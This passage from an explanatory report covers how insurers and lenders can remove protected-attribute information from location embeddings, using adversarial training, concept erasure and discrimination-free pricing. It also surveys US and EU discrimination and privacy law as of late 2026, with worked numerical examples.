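| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.14 |

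Training removed most of the correlation with race, but also about half of the correlation with passing the bar exam. The ordinary model is a simple regression, so the switch to a network could explain part of the difference. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a network of the same design trained against a gender adversary kept its correlations with grades and the bar exam.

The network with the gender adversary had a correlation of 0.43 with race, higher than the ordinary model's, so training against one attribute does not necessarily protect another. The adversary may also be too simple. The encoder is trained only against that particular network, and a stronger model trained later may still recover the attribute.

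The network trained against race also failed Coston's test for race. The test is weak evidence here because so few students are non-white, but the remaining correlation of 0.10 shows that training did not remove all information about race.

### Erasing a direction from an embedding

Linear concept erasure changes a finished embedding without retraining the encoder. A simple version finds the difference between the two groups' average embeddings and removes it from everyone's. If d is that difference and z is a customer's embedding, the new embedding is:

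z′ = z − [(z · d) ÷ (d · d)] × d

The dot means to multiply matching numbers and add up the results. Suppose group A's average is (1, 2) and group B's is (3, 4), so d is (2, 2). For a customer at (4, 2), z · d is 12 and d · d is 8, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1). The same formula changes both group averages to (−0.5, 0.5).

Once the averages are equal, a linear regression on the new embedding alone can't predict the group any better than a constant guess, but a more flexible model may still be able to. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for everyone in group A, −1 for half of group B and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so there is nothing to erase, but the number's square is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B.

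Erasure also fails in Northport and Southport. The density number has the same average for both groups, so the formula leaves it unchanged, but group membership can still be inferred by combining it with the city. Blier-Wong therefore recommends testing a transformed embedding together with the insurer's other inputs.

The loss in accuracy depends on how much useful information lies along the erased direction. An embedding of 64 numbers loses only one of its 64 directions, which may matter little. In the flood example, however, the embedding only separates Hillside from Riverside, so erasing that difference removes all information about the river.

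### Discrimination-free pricing

The remedies above change a model's inputs. Discrimination-free pricing, which Lindholm and colleagues developed, changes how the insurer calculates the price. An ordinary model that leaves out the group weights each group's expected claims by P(s | X), the probability that a customer with inputs X belongs to group s. Discrimination-free pricing replaces it with P(s), the group's share of all customers:

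price = Σₛ E[Y | X, s] × P(s)

The insurer first fits a model that includes the group, then averages its predictions using the same weights for everyone. This stops a customer's address from affecting the price by suggesting which group they belong to. In the group example, the price in both neighbourhoods is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200, or 150. In the flood example, both groups claim 180 in Riverside and 120 in Hillside, so the weights make no difference.

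| Method | Group example, Hillside and Riverside | Flood example, Hillside and Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model using the embedding | 120 and 180 | 120 and 180 |
| Embedding deleted | 150 and 150 | 150 and 150 |
| Discrimination-free pricing | 150 and 150 | 120 and 180 |

Because the insurer has compared claims within each group, it can keep the information about flood risk and remove only the inference about group membership. This is the main advantage over deletion and erasure.

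*A multi-task network approach* measured how much accuracy discrimination-free pricing loses, using simulated health insurance data with 100,000 customers. Sex was the protected attribute, and 80% of smokers were women, so a model that left out sex charged smokers roughly the women's price. Discrimination-free pricing put smokers' prices between those for men and women. Compared with a model that used sex, its loss of accuracy was 25% larger than the loss from leaving sex out. The loss would be different for another insurer, because it depends on how closely the other inputs are related to the protected attribute.

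Fitting the first model requires knowing only some customers' groups. The paper's network estimates each customer's claims under every possible group and the probability that the customer belongs to each. If a customer's group is unknown, training compares the probability-weighted average of these estimates with the customer's actual claims. When 70% of group labels were missing at random, the network's prices had 45% less error than those from a conventional model fitted only to labelled customers. With complete labels, the conventional model did slightly better.

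Discrimination-free pricing may not bring in enough money to cover claims. Suppose members of group A claim 100 everywhere, while those of group B claim 200 in Hillside and 300 in Riverside. Claims average 190, but the discrimination-free prices are 150 in Hillside and 200 in Riverside, which average 175. The insurer could replace P(s) with other fixed weights. Giving group B a weight of 60% raises the prices to 160 and 220, which average 190 and cover the claims.

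The method can also widen the gap between groups. In the lending example, losses depend on income, but the lender knows only the neighbourhood. Its ordinary charges are 120 in the better-off neighbourhood and 170 in the poorer one. Applying discrimination-free pricing to race changes them to about 111 and 183:

| | Ordinary charges | Discrimination-free charges |
|---|---|---|
| Group A average | 125 | 118 |
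| Group B average | 165 | 176 |
| High-income members of group A | 120 | 111 |
| High-income members of group B | 158 | 165 |

This happens because neighbourhood predicts income better within each racial group than across both together. The method stops neighbourhood from being used to infer race but strengthens its use to infer income, and most of group B lives in the poorer neighbourhood. The name "discrimination-free" is therefore misleading outside the method's own definition. The lender could avoid the effect by recording borrowers' incomes.

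### Two other ways to adjust prices

Charpentier and colleagues propose making the distribution of prices the same for each group. A man whose predicted risk exceeds that of 30% of men would pay a weighted average of the unadjusted prices for men and women at that rank. In their French car insurance data, 8.9% of men and 8.2% of women were expected to make a claim. A simpler adjustment that equalises only the average prices would raise women's prices by 5.8% and lower men's by 3%. With both adjustments, the insurer must know each customer's group to set the price, whereas discrimination-free pricing requires group data only to fit the model. Both adjustments would also remove the price difference between groups in the flood example, where the difference comes entirely from the river.

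Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, keep the insurer's pricing rule but change the probabilities it uses. They look for the smallest change that makes the price insensitive to a slight shift in the protected attribute. If no solution exists for several attributes together, they solve the problem for each one separately and combine the results.

They also require expected claims to stay the same for every combination of permitted inputs, which prevents some customers from subsidising others. An insurer that charges exactly the expected claims would therefore still charge 120 and 180 in the group example. The method can change only the part of a price that depends on risk beyond average claims, such as an extra charge for the chance of a very large loss. It is also awkward to apply to ethnicity, because the insurer must first turn the categories into numbers that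 can be shifted slightly, and Miao and Pesenti acknowledge that such numbers are often arbitrary.

### What else disappears when income is removed

Income is related to many things that an insurer or lender has good reasons to consider. For example, richer households can repair their roofs sooner and cope more easily with a missed pay cheque. Removing information about income from an embedding therefore also removes some of the information about these things.

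Suppose roof condition has a correlation of 0.6 with income, and claims depend on roof condition but not on income itself. If an insurer removes the part of roof condition that a linear model can predict from income, 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the variation in roof condition remains. The R² for predicting claims from roof condition falls in the same proportion, for example from 0.10 to 0.064.

The remaining number measures only whether a roof is better or worse than expected for the owner's income. A rich household with a fairly good roof and a poor household with a fairly bad one could then pay the same price, although the poor household is more likely to claim. This would make insurance cheaper for poorer customers, which some people would welcome, but other customers would pay for it. The insurer would also have less reason to reward a repair that only brings a roof up to the standard expected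 for its owner's income.

If the insurer measures roof condition directly, discrimination-free pricing with respect to income does not change how roof condition affects the price, because households with equally good roofs have the same expected claims whatever they earn. This would not work with an embedding that mixes roof condition with signs of wealth so closely that the insurer cannot separate them.

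A lender that checks borrowers' incomes directly loses less by removing income information from an embedding. It would mainly lose other information tied to income, such as the condition of the house that secures the loan, and it can have the house inspected.

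## What discrimination and privacy law covers

Most discrimination laws list protected characteristics. A company that prefers richer customers breaks such a law only if wealth is on the list or if the preference also harms a protected group. Privacy laws apply earlier, when a company collects data or draws conclusions from it, whether or not anyone is denied a loan as a result.

### Protected and unprotected attributes

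In the United States, the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. It prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to a notice from the housing department (HUD, 2026). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all kinds of loans, and its slightly different list of protected traits includes marital status and age. Neither law protects income or education in general, so a lender may openly prefer applicants who earn more.

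ECOA makes one exception for income from public assistance, which PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* lists among the law's protected characteristics. A lender may consider how much an applicant receives and how long it will last, but may not reject the applicant because the money comes from benefits. A model would therefore be using protected information if it inferred from an address that someone lives on benefits, but not if it inferred only that they have a low income.

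The states that protect "source of income" in housing make a similar exception for tenants who pay with vouchers. Washington, D.C., does too, and in July 2020 its Attorney General's Office announced lawsuits against 16 real estate companies and professionals for breaking the rule. The District's unusually long list of protected traits also includes place of residence and student enrolment, though not the degree someone holds. The same office reached a settlement with a home repair company that refused to work in certain neighbourhoods. Under a law that protects place of residence, a customer turned away because of an address doesn't have to prove anything about race.

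France has gone further than most countries, adding place of residence to its list of protected characteristics in 2014 and vulnerability due to a person's economic situation in 2016. EU law requires every member state to ban discrimination by race, ethnic origin and sex in the supply of goods and services, but not discrimination by income. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions "property" and "social origin", but it seldom gives a customer a claim against a private company. It binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law.

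### Liability without intent

A bank that uses an embedding to keep out Black applicants discriminates intentionally, even if none of its inputs records race, but the motive is hard to prove. In a 1979 constitutional case, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires choosing a policy at least partly because it will harm a group, not merely knowing that it will. By this standard, a lender that discovers a racial gap in its prices and changes nothing has not necessarily intended the gap.

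Disparate impact claims avoid this problem because they don't require proof of intent. HUD set out three steps for housing cases in 2013. Suppose that the lender in the earlier two-group example sells mortgages and uses a location embedding to charge 120 in the better-off neighbourhood and 170 in the poorer one:

1. The borrowers must show that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Group B pays 165 on average and group A pays 125. If the lender dropped the embedding and charged everyone the average loss, both groups would pay 145, so the embedding causes the whole gap of 40.
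2. The lender must show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. It can argue that losses really are higher in the poorer neighbourhood.
3. The borrowers can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less harm. Asking for proof of income predicts losses better than the embedding does and narrows the gap to 30.

On these figures the borrowers should win. In the flood example the insurer should win, because it could narrow the gap between the groups only by ignoring a real difference in risk. The outcome is less certain in the example where claims depend only on group membership, because neighbourhood helps to predict claims there only by revealing a characteristic that the insurer may not use.

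Real borrowers would struggle with the first step. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it held that a statistical gap is not enough and that plaintiffs must identify the policy that caused it. A borrower seldom knows that a lender uses an embedding. In the third step, the two sides may disagree about how much accuracy the lender should have to give up. Upstart and its outside monitor reached an impasse on this question.

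European law has a similar test for what is usually called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In a 2015 case, an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had, because of tampering, put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and below two metres elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper there complained that she couldn't read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held that the practice could amount to ethnic discrimination and that she could complain too, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The company had applied the practice to a district rather than to selected individuals, as happens when decisions rely on a location-based model.

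### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a law, so the order's effect depends on what each agency does and on the wording of each law.

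The largest change so far concerns credit. Since 1977, the rules under ECOA had recognised disparate impact, known there as the "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2026), issued a final rule that removes the test, effective 21 July. In the rule, the CFPB states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims.

The rule also restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes these changes from the point of view of the rule's opponents. According to Rouzer, the old ban prevented lenders from choosing to avoid marketing to Black communities. The change therefore matters for advertising as well as for loan decisions, since a lender could use location embeddings to choose where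 to advertise.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over all three changes. This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

In housing, HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact rule and leave the matter to the courts, but it had not finalized the repeal by the start of December. Borrowers and tenants could still sue without the rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims. They would lose the rule's settled three-step test, and probably much of the government's help. HUD had already announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize cases with clear evidence of intent, and had withdrawn its guidance on disparate impact. According to Government Executive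 (2026), sixteen states and the District of Columbia challenged the new approach in court, arguing that its funding conditions could weaken their own investigations.

Agencies have moved fastest on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* report that the Education Department and the health department did the same in July 2026. HUD proposed the same change in August. Private citizens have been unable to bring disparate impact claims under Title VI since 2001, so once an agency gives up its power to pursue them, nobody can use Title VI against unintended effects in the programmes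 it funds.

This table shows the position in December 2026.

| Decision | Main federal law | Challenge to an effect without proof of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or tenancy | Fair Housing Act | Possible in court, whatever HUD does with its rule |
| Car loan, credit card or personal loan | ECOA | Ruled out by the CFPB, with two lawsuits pending |
| Job | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Possible, because Congress wrote the test into the law in 1991 |
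| Federally funded programme | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Closed to private citizens, and several agencies have given it up |
| Price in an ordinary shop | An 1866 law on racial equality in contracts | Not possible |

Federal law therefore still gives a mortgage lender a reason to test its embedding for racial effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the credit rule will matter most for loans not tied to a home, such as credit cards and car loans.

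### The dispute over disparate impact

The administration first argues from the wording of the laws. In its August proposal, HUD (2026) relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the 2001 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. HUD argues that an agency cannot use a rule to forbid what the law permits. The CFPB makes a similar argument about ECOA. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB found that ECOA has none of the wording about "effects" that courts have relied on in other laws. The original rule was based instead on records of what members of Congress said they intended.

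HUD's second argument is that liability for unintended racial gaps can lead to racial balancing of a kind the Constitution forbids, because an organisation that could be liable has to check its results by race and may adjust them to close the gap. HUD also complains of cost and confusion, since the law seems to both forbid and require attention to race.

Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September 2026 with joint guidance, *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress, and that federal policy doesn't affect the protections in state law. They also defend the doctrine, which forbids only unjustified harm. It can also expose well-disguised intentional discrimination, such as redlining that a bank hides inside a model.

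On credit, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), cites 50 years of agreement between Congress, courts and regulators. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in the October lawsuit. In its *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026), NCLC objects that HUD is responding to an executive order and not to any change in the law.

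The argument from wording is strongest for Title VI, where the Supreme Court has already accepted most of it, and weakest for housing, where the Court rejected it in 2015. ECOA falls in between because the Court has never decided the question. HUD also cites a 2024 decision that requires courts to interpret laws themselves instead of deferring to agencies. That decision helps the administration attack old rules, but it also lets judges reject the CFPB's new one.

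How far the constitutional argument applies depends on what a company does about a gap. Charpentier and colleagues' price adjustment uses each customer's group to set the price, so if the groups were races, the company would charge people differently by race. A lender that replaces an embedding with proof of income applies the same rule to everyone, even if it looked at racial data before choosing the rule.

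The Supreme Court may soon clarify whether such a choice is allowed. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to race-neutral admissions policies for special school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland, according to the civil rights research group PRRAC (2026). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Court will review the role of disparate impact evidence. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds public schools but not private lenders, so any effect on lending would be indirect. But a broad ruling against neutral rules chosen for their racial results would make it riskier for lenders to look for less harmful alternatives.

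The rules increasingly depend on the state. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), published by a lenders' association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact rules in lending, while a similar attempt in Delaware stalled. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also lists California and Massachusetts as states with strict rules. A national car lender could therefore face a claim in New Jersey over a model that the federal regulator would no longer question.

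### Inferred data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the estimate itself, because it treats any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions and guesses, as personal data. A map of average incomes by neighbourhood is not personal data, but the figure for a neighbourhood becomes personal data when a company attaches it to a named customer. The company then needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's. The customer can ask to see the estimate and have it corrected.

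The GDPR gives stronger protection to data that reveal certain attributes, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent to use such data. Income and education are not among these attributes.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to sensitive information that someone could infer from other data. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Although a name is not sensitive in itself, readers could use it to infer the official's sexual orientation, so publishing it counted as handling sensitive data.

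Later judgments also read the law broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

A location embedding can reveal ethnic origin in a similar way. If group B makes up 80% of Riverside, a Riverside address is evidence of someone's group. A literal reading of the judgments could make almost every address in a segregated city sensitive, which would be unworkable for delivery firms and banks. The judgments do not settle how reliable an inference must be before the protection applies, so even a company that never tries to infer ethnicity cannot safely assume that its embeddings are exempt.

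Estimating someone's income falls under the GDPR's weaker rules on profiling, which the regulation defines as automated evaluation of a person, including their economic situation, location and movements. Anyone can stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing by objecting. People also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A company that only sells income estimates could be covered for the same reason.

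The person can also ask for an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to learn how her data had affected the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that uses 64 unnamed numbers from an embedding may not be able to explain its result any more clearly than such a formula would.

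The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits, or set prices for life and health insurance. Providers will have to examine their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lawmakers postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027. Car and home insurance are not on the list, so an insurer that uses a satellite image to price home insurance would escape these duties. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some practices, including sorting people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions. That ban does not cover estimating wealth from a photograph.

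The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company sells information about a person for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. The buyer must tell people if the information counts against them, and they can dispute it. The Act does not cover an estimate that a lender makes from its own data. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating income data sold by brokers as a credit report regardless of the buyer's purpose, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

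California comes closest to the European approach. Its privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even if the company drew them from public sources. Such rights can reveal hidden estimates. Consumer Reports described one Kroger shopper who used a state privacy law to get a 62-page profile from the supermarket chain.

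Many other states let people opt out of profiling that leads to serious decisions, such as those on loans or housing. Virginia's law, for example, defines profiling to include predictions about a person's economic situation, but does not list economic situation among the sensitive data that require consent. The list does include precise location, defined as a position accurate to within 1,750 feet. As with the FTC's orders against location brokers, a company can often stay outside such definitions by using larger areas, which are accurate enough to estimate a neighbourhood's income. Many state privacy laws also exempt banks, or the customer data that banks handle under a federal financial privacy law, so they give loan applicants little protection.

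### Rules on insurance and prices

Some newer laws regulate how a company uses data rather than how it got the data. Colorado's 2021 insurance law covers "external consumer data", which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting and which includes location, home ownership, occupation, education and shopping habits. Insurers may use such data, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. The law therefore treats education as a possible proxy, not as a protected characteristic.

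Under the law, discrimination is unfair if the data are correlated with a protected characteristic and their use harms the group with that characteristic disproportionately, beyond what the group's losses and costs reasonably explain. This last condition could permit many price differences. In the group example, members of group B pay an average of 168 and claim 200. Read literally, the law may allow these prices because group B pays less than its losses would justify, even though Prince and Schwarcz would call them proxy discrimination. The D.C. study of car insurance found the same pattern, with higher prices for Black drivers but even higher losses.

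Colorado's regulator applied detailed governance rules to life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. A 2023 draft rule on testing life insurance would have required insurers to estimate customers' race from their names and addresses and to investigate premium gaps of 5% or more. Such estimates often miss Black customers in rich, mostly white areas.

States have acted before Congress on personalised pricing for ordinary purchases. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have banned it and 24 states have proposed similar measures, according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*. New York instead requires a shop to state next to a price if an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Customers can't tell from the notice whether their price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

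The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) follows the same approach. The agency published it on 19 August and accepted comments until 25 September. The agency acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised prices outright, so it relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Under the proposal, where customers expect everyone to see the same price, a shop should disclose that the price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on and what types of data it uses.

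In one of the FTC's examples, a shop raises a customer's price because of information about their disposable income. The customer may believe the price is a discount earned by past purchases, and so may not shop elsewhere. In another example, a grocery chain charges a customer more for milk because it knows from its data that several children live in the home. The FTC takes no position on whether these practices would still be unfair if fully disclosed. It treats insurance and credit separately because their prices have always depended on the individual customer's risk.

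Consumer groups consider the proposal too weak. Consumer Reports argues that shoppers should not have to read a detailed disclosure for every item, and that a disclosure is useful only if it shows how the price compares with the usual price. A coalition of 27 organisations asked the FTC to ban the practice outright (Smith, 2026, *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition*).

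Other critics think the proposal goes too far. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) calls it one-size-fits-all guidance and welcomes that the FTC never turned an earlier, much broader plan, which covered personalised pricing among many other concerns, into rules. According to ConsumerAffairs, retail associations want to protect loyalty schemes, which depend on customer data, and argue that shops have little reason to raise prices secretly because they would lose customers. That is plausible where customers can compare prices, but a shopper who doesn't know that a price is personalised has no reason to compare it. A ban would also end personalised prices that help poorer customers, whereas a disclosure requirement would allow them to continue.

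The policy statement also leaves unclear whether it covers prices set by area. The FTC accepts that prices may vary with local costs and demand. A shop that used an embedding to identify poor districts with few competing shops could charge everyone there the same higher price and argue that the price was regional, not personalised. Staples's pricing was similar. The statement would not bind the FTC or the courts, so the agency would have to prove in each case that a practice broke an existing law.

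### Treating people differently by inferred income

Suppose two American towns have the same mix of races, ages and sexes, but one is much poorer. A car lender that knows only its customers' addresses infers the difference from an embedding and charges everyone in the poorer town more. A well-paid resident there pays too much because of their neighbours' incomes. They would have had no claim under ECOA even before the 2026 rule, because no protected group fares worse than another.

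If more Black borrowers live in the poorer town, the pricing may have a racial effect that can be challenged, at least under some states' laws. That effect is difficult to detect because each borrower sees only one price and the lender generally isn't allowed to ask about race. An outside group would need prices for many borrowers and would have to estimate their race. Unless someone shows that a protected group is worse off, the lender can usually keep basing prices on inferred income.
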